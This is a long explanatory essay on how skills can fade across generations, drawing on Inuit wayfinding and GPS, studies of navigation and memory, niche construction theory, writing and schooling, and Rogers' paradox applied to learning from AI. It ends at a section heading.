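Many younger Inuit in the Canadian Arctic never learned ways of navigating that older people around them still know. GPS, the satellite system that shows travellers where they are, may not be to blame. Hunters in Igloolik, a settlement on a small island in Nunavut, were just starting to use it when the anthropologist Claudio Aporta first visited in 1998. His *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003) describes how they found their way with and without it. He wrote the chapter on GPS with Eric Higgs, and they published it in 2005 as "Satellite Culture".

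### Reading wind, snow and sky

The land around Igloolik is low, with few landmarks, and for much of the year people travel over sea ice. Hunters there traditionally travelled without maps or compasses. They named four winds and worked out 16 bearings from them. But the wind can shift without a traveller noticing, so they relied more on snowdrifts. The prevailing wind, Uangnaq, blows from the west-northwest and shapes drifts called *uqalurait* that point in that direction. A traveller can use them to hold a course even in a blizzard.

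Hunters also used the stars, the tides and the flight of birds. The essay *Arctic Wayfinders* explains that the North Star is a poor guide that far north because it stands too high in the sky. People relied on named places for directions. Theo Ikummaq, an Igloolik hunter, said that a GPS receiver shows a young person where a place is, while an elder describes everything the traveller will pass on the way, such as a bay, a point or a stone cairn.

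Boys learned wayfinding by travelling with older relatives rather than through lessons. The relatives would stop for tea and ask them to point out where various places lay. Dog teams were slow and quiet, so travellers had plenty of time to look around and talk.

### What changed before GPS

Much of this apprenticeship had broken down before anyone in Igloolik owned a GPS receiver. Children in the region have grown up in permanent settlements since 1959. They spent their days at school, and hunters with jobs had to fit their trips into weekends. The Indigenous Peoples Atlas of Canada notes that children no longer automatically travel with their parents. Snowmobiles replaced dog teams, so the trips that families still made were faster and noisier.

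Schooling had disrupted the learning of wayfinding even earlier. Pearce (2011), in *Transmission of Environmental Knowledge and Land Skills in Adaptation to Climate Change*, describes the mission schools of the 1940s and 1950s, which took many Inuit children away from their families and forbade them to speak their own languages. The children went home only for the summer, so they missed the season when they could have learned to read snowdrifts.

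The first GPS receivers reached Igloolik in the mid-1990s. By 1998 about 40 hunters owned one, and 20 to 30 were using it or learning to. Use grew quickly after 2000, when the US government stopped deliberately reducing the signal's accuracy and cheaper models with built-in maps became available. GPS has since become standard equipment for most Inuit travellers.

Ikummaq said in 2000 that some people his age relied on GPS because their fathers had never taken them out on the land to teach them. They were already adults when GPS arrived, so GPS can't be why they missed that teaching, although it may have given them less reason to learn wayfinding later.

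### How hunters combined the two methods

Inuit who had grown up on the land generally didn't use GPS. Experienced hunters used it now and then, and younger hunters who knew less relied on it most.

GPS helped most in fog, which can hide every landmark. Hunters without it usually stopped and waited, unless they were in a boat and could read the tides. It was also popular for hunting walrus, which often rest on floating ice far from shore. A hunter who can head straight back to camp needs less fuel and has more room for meat. In one blizzard, an elder named Lukie Airut led a group most of the way to a cabin by his own methods, reaching the right lake. He then asked a companion with GPS, which was better at finding a small target in snow, to find the cabin itself.

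Aporta met members of an elders' association in 2001, and they all admired GPS but worried about its effect on younger people. They pointed out that receivers can break, and the screens of early ones froze within seconds in an Arctic winter. They expected some of their knowledge to be lost, and feared that inexperienced hunters would follow the straight-line route on a GPS receiver onto thin ice.

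Louis Alianakuluk, an elder, described a search for a missing traveller in a blizzard. The searchers were following a man with GPS when Alianakuluk realised that they were heading for pressure ridges, where the ice has buckled into rough walls, and perhaps for the edge of the solid ice. He took the lead, steered by the snowdrifts and brought them to the right place by a safer route.

GPS gave the right destination but no warning about the ice in between. A searcher who could navigate only by GPS could not have noticed the mistake until the group reached the ridges. In the terms used for AI, Alianakuluk still had the verification capacity that the others needed. These individual stories can't show whether GPS made travel safer overall, but they do suggest that it was safest for people who could navigate without it.

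### Does GPS make people worse navigators?

Psychologists have studied whether GPS weakens the abilities of people who use it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. The participants explored virtual mazes surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks, and had to learn which paths led to hidden objects. They could do this by remembering where the paths lay in relation to the landmarks, which depends on the hippocampus. They could instead memorise a series of turns, which depends on a different brain region and is closer to following GPS directions.

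People who had spent more hours using GPS over their lifetimes noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew poorer maps of a maze afterwards (−0.22). Each correlation is weak and accounts for at most 7% of the variation between people. Lifetime GPS use was significantly related to only five of the 11 measures of navigation, and heavy users learned the mazes as quickly as anyone else.

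About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a follow-up. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had got worse at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and used fewer landmarks (−0.32). These correlations are larger, but with 13 people a few unusual results could produce them. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Dahmani and Bohbot still think GPS probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators simply used GPS more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they didn't. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They had no significant link with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on a later test. So poor navigators may have used GPS more without realising they were poor navigators.

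Experiments show more clearly that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or from memory after a guide had shown them the way once. The GPS group were worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. Failing to learn particular streets is different from losing the ability to learn streets at all.

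Brain imaging fits the same account. In an experiment by Hugo Spiers's group, people watching a film simulation of a journey had less activity in the hippocampus when they received directions at each turn than when they had to choose the way themselves. As with the essay writers who used ChatGPT, the lower activity isn't evidence of damage.

Dahmani and Bohbot also cite studies of London taxi drivers, who must memorise the city's streets. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found that these drivers had more grey matter in the back of the hippocampus than bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. Those studies concern years of intense practice and don't show that an ordinary driver's hippocampus shrinks when a phone gives the directions.

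The evidence that GPS harms adults' general ability to navigate is suggestive at best. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) note that little research has examined the link between GPS use and people's ability to find their way unaided.

### Fewer demonstrations for the next generation

A skill can disappear even if no adult forgets it. Pearce asked men in Ulukhaktok, an Inuit community in the Northwest Territories, which of 83 skills they had learned and how. For some of these skills, the table shows the share of men who had learned each one by doing it, not just by watching.

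| Skill | Men aged 18–34 (28 men) | Men aged 35–49 (11 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating by landforms | 93% | 100% |
| Navigating by snowdrifts | 29% | 100% |
| Navigating by the stars | 21% | 91% |
| Travelling on sea ice in winter | 57% | 100% |
| Navigating by GPS | 54% | 82% |
| Reading a weather forecast | 96% | 82% |

Fewer of the younger men than of the older men knew how to use GPS, so the younger men had not simply replaced navigating by snowdrifts with GPS. At least five of the 28 had learned neither method by doing it. The older men had learned to use snowdrifts at 18, on average, and GPS at 30, so they were adding GPS to a skill they already had.

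The groups were small, and the men were recalling what they had learned. Some of the younger men may still learn more, but most were already past the age at which the older men had typically learned to navigate by snowdrifts.

Young men seem to have learned much more when they had someone to teach them. Those whose father was their main teacher had learned 48% of the navigation skills by doing them, compared with 24% for those taught by neither a father nor a grandfather. Three men adopted by their grandfathers had learned 71%. The younger men's level of schooling made no clear difference. Only a handful of the men had no teacher, but the comparisons fit what people in Igloolik said about fathers who hadn't taken their sons out.

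A skill can stop passing from one generation to the next even without a new navigation tool, as happened with winter seal hunting. Fur prices collapsed in the 1980s, so families had less reason to make hunting trips and less money for equipment. Of the older men, 82% had learned to hunt seals in winter, compared with 39% of the younger ones. The older men still remembered how to do it, but their sons had had fewer chances to go along.

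A hypothetical example shows how GPS could add to such a loss. Suppose a child has to watch an adult navigate by snowdrifts on 100 trips to learn the skill. A father who makes 40 trips a year and always takes his child gives 400 demonstrations in ten years. If the family settles in town and he makes only 20 trips a year, with the child on half of them, he gives 100 demonstrations in ten years, which is just enough. If he also uses GPS on half of his trips, both with and without the child, the child sees only 50 demonstrations and never learns the skill. The father still navigates by snowdrifts ten times a year, which may well be enough to keep his own skill.

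In this example, settled life removed 300 of the demonstrations and GPS only 50, yet the child would still have learned wayfinding if GPS had not arrived. A new tool can therefore prevent learning even when earlier changes removed far more of the demonstrations. The child then grows up unable to demonstrate wayfinding to others, so the next generation inherits different surroundings, which is an example of niche construction.

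Nobody has measured how many demonstrations a child needs to learn to navigate by snowdrifts, or how often fathers with GPS stop giving these demonstrations. The figures from Ulukhaktok can't rule out that some older men who had kept the skill taught it less because they had GPS.

### Teaching the skill on purpose

Communities have tried to replace some of the lost teaching. In Igloolik, elders ran a land-skills course because teaching within extended families was no longer working well. Takano (2012), in *Bonding with the Land (3)*, reports that people there also felt the school was failing to teach what they considered important. The Igloolik Research Centre tried to use young people's fascination with GPS to interest them in the older methods, and offered courses in Inuktitut, the local language. Aporta and Higgs say that interest in traditional wayfinding and the number of GPS units in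 use both grew, but there was no formal evaluation.

In Ulukhaktok, 59% of the younger men had learned to build a sled by taking a course. They could build a whole sled under supervision, but few had built or repaired one since. Courses can evidently teach a skill to people who would otherwise have missed it, but they don't provide the regular use that once made learners into experts.

Most of the longer camps for young people took place in summer, when they couldn't practise navigating by snowdrifts. The programmes mainly served people under 19, so young adults who had missed out had few ways to catch up. The Canadian Rangers, a group of part-time military reservists, ran one regular winter exercise for adults, which taught GPS and mapping. Pearce recommends multi-day trips in other seasons and help for people who have no one in the family to teach them.

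More recent projects have tried to combine the methods. Longreads' *With Old Traditions and New Tech, Young Inuit Chart Their Changing Landscape* (2022) describes young Inuit using new equipment and their elders' knowledge to map a changing coastline and make travel safer. Climate change gives such work a practical purpose and has made some of the old weather signs less reliable.

### Navigation as a model for judgment

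Navigating by snowdrifts is very different from exercising judgment in general. Aporta and Higgs object to predicting a technology's effects without looking at how people use it. They criticise an earlier study of snowmobiles in Lapland for treating the upheaval there as what any major innovation would probably bring. They point out that the magnetic compass didn't displace the older navigation methods of Inuit hunters or Pacific sailors. By the same argument, we can't predict what chatbots will do in a school or a law firm from what happened with GPS in Igloolik.

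Navigation also relies on fairly specialised mental processes. The 13 drivers who returned after three years scored the same as before on tests of verbal memory and non-verbal intelligence, though a modest decline could go undetected in such a small group. This fits Cash and colleagues' argument that losing practice at one skill needn't weaken a person's basic abilities.

Pearce argues that learning to hunt and travel also teaches patience, close observation and self-control under pressure, which are useful in other parts of life. If so, a young person who misses the apprenticeship loses a chance to develop these qualities as well as to learn navigation. But his study counted practical skills and didn't test whether the men who had learned more of them showed better judgment in anything else.

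## Writing, schooling and genes: how a changed environment is inherited

The changed surroundings of children in Igloolik are an example of niche construction. The biologists John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the theory, and its mathematics can help show how long the effects of a habit last after people give it up.

### What past generations leave behind

*Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 1996) takes one of its main examples from Darwin's work on earthworms. Worms burrow, drag leaves underground and leave casts on the surface, which changes the soil's structure and chemistry over many generations. Worms today therefore live in soil that their ancestors changed. If soil conditions affect which kinds of skin help a worm survive, genes for burrowing can influence how skin evolves many generations later.

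When worms start working the soil, many generations pass before it has changed enough to affect their other traits. If they stopped, the improved soil would remain for a while, and natural selection would keep pushing those traits in the old direction. Odling-Smee and colleagues call this evolutionary "momentum". They add that the lag can be dangerous, because a population may lose genetic variants before the environment has changed enough to favour them.

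Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, turned this into a model of people, who learn habits from their parents. In the simplest version, the amount of some resource in the environment (R) is the average of what the last n generations did:

R = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Each x is the share of people in one generation who practised the habit. Suppose R is the average of x over the last five generations, and everyone takes up the habit at once. R is then 0.2 in the first generation, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third. In the model, a gene that is useful when the resource is common has an advantage only when R is above 0.5, so selection starts to favour it in the third generation. If everyone drops the habit after R has reached 1, R falls to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4, so selection still favours the gene for the first two generations in which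 nobody practises the habit.

A more realistic version allows the resource to decay and renew itself:

R now = k₁ × (R one generation ago) + k₂ × x + k₃

Here k₁ is the share of the resource that lasts from one generation to the next, k₂ is how much the habit adds, and k₃ is how much arrives without anyone's help. (The full equation also covers habits that use the resource up.) How long a habit's effects last depends heavily on how durable its products are. With k₁ at 0.5, k₂ at 0.4 and k₃ at 0.1, the resource falls below half its maximum in the second generation after people stop the habit. With k₁ at 0.9, k₂ at 0.08 and k₃ at 0.02, the maximum is the same, but the resource doesn't fall below half of it until the tenth generation.

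A habit's effects can also depend on other features of the environment. Laland and colleagues describe yam farmers in West Africa who cut clearings in the rainforest. Water collects in the clearings, mosquitoes breed in it and malaria spreads, which favours the sickle-cell gene because people with one copy are better protected. Rainfall also affects how much water collects, so the number of yam farmers is a poor guide to how common the gene will be. The number of people using AI may likewise be a poor guide to lost skills, because much depends on how schools and employers respond.

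Laland and colleagues found that lags are usually shorter when people learn the habit than when they inherit it through genes, because culture changes faster. They also found that a habit can take over even if the people who practise it have fewer surviving children. In one example, natural selection favours habit E over habit e, but e spreads through the whole population because three-quarters of the children whose parents have different habits take up e. So we can't assume that natural selection will remove a harmful habit before it becomes universal.

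### Plato's complaint about writing

Writing is a good case for this theory because people have relied on it for about 5,000 years and some of its early users thought it would make them worse at thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks and stop exercising their memories. He also expects readers to seem to know things they don't understand. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, a recent philosophy paper, traces current worries about GPS and lost skills back to Plato.

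Thamus may have been right that writing weakens memory. Someone who has to memorize a long poem gets practice that someone with a written copy does not. But nobody tested the unaided memory of ancient Greeks before and after they learned to read, so we can't tell how much they lost. Thamus also left out what people would gain by learning to use writing.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues studied some of those gains in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). They scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal who were looking at text, faces and other images or listening to speech. Ten of the adults couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In those who could read, part of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words, and the visual system responded more strongly to other images. Their brains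 also responded more to the sounds of speech.

The researchers found that learning to read may have a drawback, because better readers had a slightly weaker response to faces in the area that responds to written words, perhaps because words and faces compete for space there. As with the scans of people using ChatGPT or GPS, the weaker response doesn't show that readers are worse at recognising people. Literate and illiterate adults also tend to differ in schooling and income, so literacy may not explain all the differences between them. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults, so they don't depend on learning in childhood.

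In the model's terms, writing left later generations a resource made up of books, records and people who could teach reading. If a whole generation failed to learn to read, its books might survive for centuries, but the last teacher would die within a lifetime, so a society could keep its stored knowledge but lose the skill needed to use it. Something like this happened with Egyptian hieroglyphs. The last known inscription dates from AD 394, and for about 1,400 years people lived among the monuments without being able to read them, until Jean-François Champollion deciphered the script in the 1820s.

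### What years of schooling add

People have to learn to read before they can use books, which takes years of practice and usually a teacher. Societies that depended on writing eventually built schools for nearly everyone. It is hard to tell whether those schools made people better at thinking, because children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in school longer.

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies that had a way to separate the effect of education from the tendency of high scorers to stay in school longer. The results are on the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

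| How the studies isolated the effect of education | Gain per extra year | Average age at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for a test taken before people's education diverged | 1.2 points | 63 |
| Using laws that made people stay in school longer | 2.1 points | 48 |
| Comparing children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points | 10 |

Studies of new schooling laws probably provide the best evidence on lasting effects. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but some districts did so earlier than others. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used the difference in timing to estimate that a year of school added 3.7 points to young men's scores on military service tests. Such studies mainly measure the effect on people who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, so they don't show what an extra year of university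 would do.

The gain of 5.2 points is less impressive than it looks, because the children took the tests soon after the lessons and gained more on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, than on other tests (6.2 points against 3.8). Nobody checked whether these gains lasted into adulthood. The effect shrank with age in the studies that adjusted for an earlier score, from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83, but it didn't shrink significantly in the studies of new laws.

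Schooling improved performance on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed as well as vocabulary. This complicates Cash and colleagues' argument that basic abilities are resilient, which they base on the fact that practising one memory task doesn't improve thinking in general. A year of school provides far more practice than a memory game, and of more varied kinds, so it may improve thinking in general even though the game doesn't. But most of the studies used separate tests and didn't measure general intelligence, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't say whether education raises an underlying ability or a collection of specific skills.

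Their studies also measured years of education rather than how much thinking students did. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that schooling may produce the gains by teaching some of the material on the tests, training abstract reasoning, and developing concentration and self-control. If the gains come mostly from practice in reasoning and concentrating, a student who hands most of the work to a chatbot could gain less from the same number of years in school. Nobody has tested this with intelligence scores.

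The history of writing therefore gives some reason for optimism about AI. Writing took over part of the work of memory, and the institutions that came with it built new abilities. By the measures we have, the gains were substantial. But writing existed for thousands of years before most people went to school, and most of the world's adults couldn't read until well into the twentieth century. The benefits came from a long and expensive effort to teach people, which the invention of writing did not guarantee.

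Chatbots also require much less skill to use than books. Anyone who wanted the benefits of writing had a strong reason to learn to read, whereas a person who can't write an essay can get one from a chatbot by asking. Schools may still decide to teach the skills that AI makes less necessary, but students will not have the same strong reason to learn them.

### Scores that rose and fell between brothers

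Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In some countries scores have since levelled off or fallen. Norway has unusually good records of both the rise and the fall, because nearly all young men took the same kind of test for military service.

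Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, analysed the IQ scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the 1975 birth year and then fell. Some researchers had suggested that the fall was genetic. On this view, people with lower ability had been having more children for decades, and improvements in schooling, nutrition and health care had hidden the effect until they stopped.

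Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested the idea by comparing brothers, and found that their scores rose and fell in the same way as the population's. If a genetic decline explained the fall, it should appear between families but not between brothers in the same family, because full brothers get their genes from the same two parents and a younger brother's genes are on average no worse than an older one's.

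That match depended on statistical adjustments. Bratsberg's account for general readers, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), explains that a simpler analysis also found a rise and a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. The two matched once the researchers allowed for regression to the mean, for changes in how birth order affected scores, and for a growing number of men with no recorded score, whose brothers tended to score low. So the finding that brothers' scores fell is more secure than the finding that the environment explains the whole decline. The data also did not support the idea that people with lower ability were having more children, since among men, those with higher ability had more.

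Bratsberg and Rogeberg couldn't identify what in the environment had changed, but chatbots can't have been the cause, because the youngest men in the study reached 18 in 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT appeared. Scores had been falling elsewhere too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a Danish study, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Anyone who finds lower scores among teenagers in the 2030s will have to separate the effect of AI from a decline that had already begun.

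Older tools may have played a part. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, describes a sharp decline in Norwegian arithmetic and vocabulary scores from the mid-1990s. Some researchers blame social and technological changes, including reliance on digital tools for calculation and an outdated vocabulary test. If young men could no longer do sums without a calculator, they had lost some unaided performance, but not knowing words that nobody used any more would be very little loss. The review also mentions a more recent study that attributes much of the change to how the tests work and to people's abilities becoming more specialised.

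The Norwegian data show that a shared environment can raise or lower a whole population's scores within a couple of decades, with differences appearing even between children of the same parents. A change caused by the environment may be easier to reverse than a genetic one, if people can find the cause.

### How fast genes can change

Culture also changes how common some genetic variants are, but slowly. The best-studied example is the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Most mammals, including most humans, stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after they are weaned. In some populations with a long history of dairy farming, many people carry a genetic variant that lets them produce lactase for life. *Niche construction in the human sciences* attributes the spread of such variants to selection caused by dairying, and mentions a review that linked 27 genes to changes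 in diet that came with agriculture.

The process took thousands of years. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), Richard Evershed and colleagues found that people in Europe were using milk by about 7000 BC, but the ability to digest it as an adult became common only around 1000 BC. Their results also suggest that drinking milk wasn't enough to make the variant valuable. The variant may have mattered most during famines and disease outbreaks, when digestive trouble could kill someone who was already weak.

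Even strong selection can take thousands of years to make a rare gene variant common. Suppose a person needs only one copy of a variant to benefit from it, and that carriers have 5% more surviving children than everyone else, which is a large advantage. The variant would take about 113 generations to go from 1% of the gene pool to 50%, or about 3,400 years at 30 years per generation.

Thousands of genetic variants influence a trait such as a test score, each by a tiny amount. For traits like this, biologists estimate the speed of change with the breeder's equation:

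change per generation = h² × S

Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. S is the difference between the average of parents, weighted by their number of children, and the average of their whole generation. If heritability were 0.5 and parents averaged one point below their generation, the next generation would score half a point lower for genetic reasons. That is less than 0.2 points per decade, about an eighteenth of the speed of the Flynn effect.

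To match the Flynn effect's three points per decade, genetic change would have to raise scores by nine points per generation. With the same heritability, parents would have to score an average of 18 points above the population mean, as they would if only the top 28% of scorers had children. Nothing like this happened in Norway or anywhere else, so the breeder's equation, like the comparison of brothers, points to the environment rather than genes.

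The equation assumes that a person's genes affect only that person's own traits. Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, modelled what happens when genes also lead people to change an environment that others share and later generations inherit. A person's genes then affect the traits of many others, including unrelated people. For example, an inherited tendency to build and support schools could raise the test scores of a whole town. As a result, traits can change at a considerably different speed. The result is theoretical, and nobody has estimated the size of the effect for human abilities.

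Genetic variants associated with longer education have slowly become less common in Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues used these variants to give Icelanders a genetic score. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and this pattern was stronger among women. Among nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score missed most of the genetic component of education, and the researchers thought the full component could be falling two or three times as fast.

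Even a fall of 0.03 standard deviations per decade would be small next to the environmental changes. If it lowered test scores by the same amount, which probably overstates the effect, scores would drop by 0.45 IQ points per decade, about 15% of the rate of the Flynn effect. Icelanders born later in the century spent more years in education despite the genetic trend. The Icelandic and Norwegian results on family size seem to disagree, but the Icelandic effect was weaker in men, and the Norwegian researchers measured men's abilities, not their genes.

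The Icelandic result shows how a cultural institution can affect selection. If people inclined to study put off having children to do so, universities create selection against that inclination. Kong and colleagues found that the link with family size remained after they adjusted for people's level of education, so time spent studying can't be the whole explanation.

### Could AI make brains smaller?

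Among other possibilities for the very long run, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks speculated in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024) that AI could add to a recent trend towards smaller brains. Brains use about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby with a large head is harder to give birth to. If machines did more of people's remembering and calculating, a large brain might bring fewer benefits, while these drawbacks would remain.

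Biologists disagree about whether human brains have shrunk in the last few thousand years. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 skulls and concluded that brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people needed less brain tissue once groups could store and share knowledge, an argument similar to the one about AI. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such change. They noted that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, and few came from the period when the shrinkage was said to have begun. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, although the timing and causes remain open.

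Even if brains did shrink, people may not have become less intelligent. Among people alive today, brain size is only weakly related to test scores, and it also depends on body size and diet.

*An introduction to niche construction theory* sets out a test for claims like Brooks's. Researchers have to show that organisms changed their environment significantly, that the change altered natural selection, and that a population evolved in response. People have changed their environment by building AI, but there is no evidence yet on the other two points. It is also hard to guess which abilities AI would favour or neglect over several centuries, because the technology has changed a great deal in just four years.

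### Who gains when a niche changes

Philosophers have also used niche construction theory to ask whether a new technology leaves people better or worse off during their own lives. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* treats a technology as disruptive when it breaks up people's settled ways of dealing with their surroundings and forces them to find new ones. Mechanical ventilators did this in medicine. They could keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped, so doctors needed the new concept of brain death.

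The paper argues that disruption is neither good nor bad in itself. It can help people whose old surroundings suited them badly. Dyslexia, for example, became a serious handicap only in societies that expected everyone to read. Software that reads text aloud and helps with spelling could make school much easier for a dyslexic student, even if it reduced other students' practice.

Harm can also take time to appear. The paper discusses Tommaso Bertolotti and Lorenzo Magnani's idea of a "terminator niche", in which people come to depend on knowledge stored outside their heads that seems helpful at first but does damage later. Their example is the software that financial markets rely on. We would expect such a delay from the resource equation, because the effects build up gradually while the benefits arrive at once. People may therefore judge the tool before most of the harm has appeared.

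The harm a technology does often depends on the resources people have to adapt to it, so the same technology can widen existing inequalities. If chatbots made take-home essays useless as a test of writing, a school with small classes could replace them with supervised writing and spoken exams. A school with too few teachers to do either might keep setting essays that the chatbots write. Students at both schools would have the same chatbots but inherit different surroundings, and only those at the first would get much practice in writing.

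People can't always protect themselves from the effects of AI by refusing to use it. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* points out that changes in a wider environment always affect the narrower environments inside it, while changes in one person's surroundings may affect nobody else. A student who avoids chatbots still has to take courses, and later apply for jobs, designed for chatbot users.

These arguments are conceptual, so they can't show how common the harms are. Niche construction theory also can't settle what counts as harm. If a change makes people more productive but less independent, someone has to decide which matters more. The paper rates generative AI as highly disruptive by every standard it uses, and its effects as unlikely to be reversed. The claim about reversal may be too sweeping, because some parts of a niche are much easier to restore than others. A school could bring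 back handwritten exams within a year, but if it had no teachers left who could write well without AI, training new ones would take much longer.

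## Learning first-hand when copying AI is cheap

Each generation inherits knowledge that earlier people found out for themselves. *Individual learning* means finding something out first-hand, by trial, observation or reasoning. The learner spends the time and risks failure, even though other people can use the result. *Social learning* means acquiring knowledge or behaviour from others, which usually takes less time and effort. Asking a chatbot counts as social learning, because companies train chatbots on what people have written.

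When asking an AI takes almost no effort, people have less reason to find things out for themselves, even if they still can. A society's knowledge could then stagnate or shrink without anyone losing a skill. Two mathematical models, one from anthropology and one from economics, describe how this might happen.

### Why cheap copying may leave nobody better off

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) asked whether a species that evolves the ability to learn from others must be better off for it. Rats, for example, can find new things to eat by trying unfamiliar foods, but they sometimes eat poison. Copying an older rat's diet is safer, but it never leads to the discovery of a new food.

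Rogers then imagined an animal called the "snerdwump", whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, which pay a cost to find out which behaviour suits the current environment. Others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. If the right behaviour is worth 1, the average gains are:

individual learner's gain = 1 − c

copier's gain = (1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

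Here c is the amount that individual learning subtracts from an animal's gain, u is the chance that the environment changes in a given generation, and p is the share of the population that copies. Suppose c is 0.3 and u is 0.1. Individual learners always gain 0.7. If 10% of the population copies, copiers gain 0.89, because most of the animals they copy have checked the environment themselves. Copiers therefore leave more offspring than individual learners, and copying spreads. If 90% copied, copiers would gain only 0.47, because most would be copying other copiers, whose information might be many generations old.

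Copying stops spreading at about 74% of the population, where both groups gain 0.7, exactly what everyone gained before copying appeared. This result, in which easy copying spreads through a population without raising its average success, is known as *Rogers' paradox*. In the long run, the copiers haven't made anyone worse off, but they have lost their initial benefit.

The paradox arises only when the environment changes. *The evolution of social learning*, an online tutorial, simulates a population whose environment has a 10% chance of changing in each generation. About 80% of the population end up copying, with no average gain. When the environment never changes, copiers take over almost completely and do better than individual learners, because what the first learners found out stays true. By the same reasoning, relying on a chatbot for Latin grammar should do little harm to collective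 knowledge, but relying on one for a programming library that changes every few months is riskier.

### Copying an AI that has learned from everyone

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to a version of this model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Someone who tries to work out the best behaviour alone succeeds 62.7% of the time. People with the best behaviour are "adapted" and have a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, compared with 85% for everyone else. Newcomers replace those who don't survive and inherit the survivors' ways of learning.

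When people learn only on their own, the long-run share of adapted people is 0.58, which is 0.627 multiplied by the survival rate of 0.93. The share stays at 0.58 when people can also copy one another without penalty, as Rogers would have predicted.

The AI in the simulation learns from the whole population after every step. If 58% of people are adapted, it gives the right answer 58% of the time, and asking it carries no penalty. The long-run share of adapted people is still 58%. Collins and colleagues also made the AI relatively more attractive by raising the penalty for copying other people or making such copying less reliable, and the share didn't change. This AI spreads what people have learned without adding to it, and it gives them a reason to stop learning first-hand.

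Survival here is best understood as a stand-in for people dropping ways of learning that don't work, since following a chatbot's bad advice about a spreadsheet isn't fatal. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) uses a model without survival. People either find a fact out themselves, which reduces what they gain from knowing it, or ask an AI trained on what people wrote earlier, and they switch to whichever option leaves them better off. If the right answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes 0.3 off that, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. When the AI is more accurate than that, more people ask it and fewer find things out, so the next AI learns from more outdated text. People go back to finding things out when it is less accurate.

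If 5% of facts change between one AI and the next, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out the answer themselves. People gain when the AI first arrives, because most of them have recently been learning first-hand and the AI has good material to copy. They lose that gain as they come to rely on the AI.

Le also found an exception. If finding things out is much harder for some people than for others, those who find it hardest get a lasting benefit from the AI. In one example, the effort required ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6 and AI wrote 30% of the training text. The average payoff was 0.84 with the AI and 0.70 without it. This effort does differ in real life, as a tenant would need far longer than a lawyer to work out what a lease means. So the strict claim that nobody benefits from easy copying is probably wrong for AI, though the AI's accuracy still depends on the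 people who keep finding things out.

Le tested one part of the theory on small language models. The models learned where 2,000 invented people lived. Each new model started from the previous one and trained on text that was 30% up to date and 70% written by its predecessor. When nobody moved house, the later models named the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between one model and the next, accuracy fell to 28%, and the models named a city where the person used to live 21% of the time. Models trained only on up-to-date text gave such outdated answers at most 3% of the time. The experiment shows that copied knowledge becomes outdated in language models much as Rogers described, but it didn't test Le's assumption that real users stop finding things out for themselves.

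### Checking what was copied

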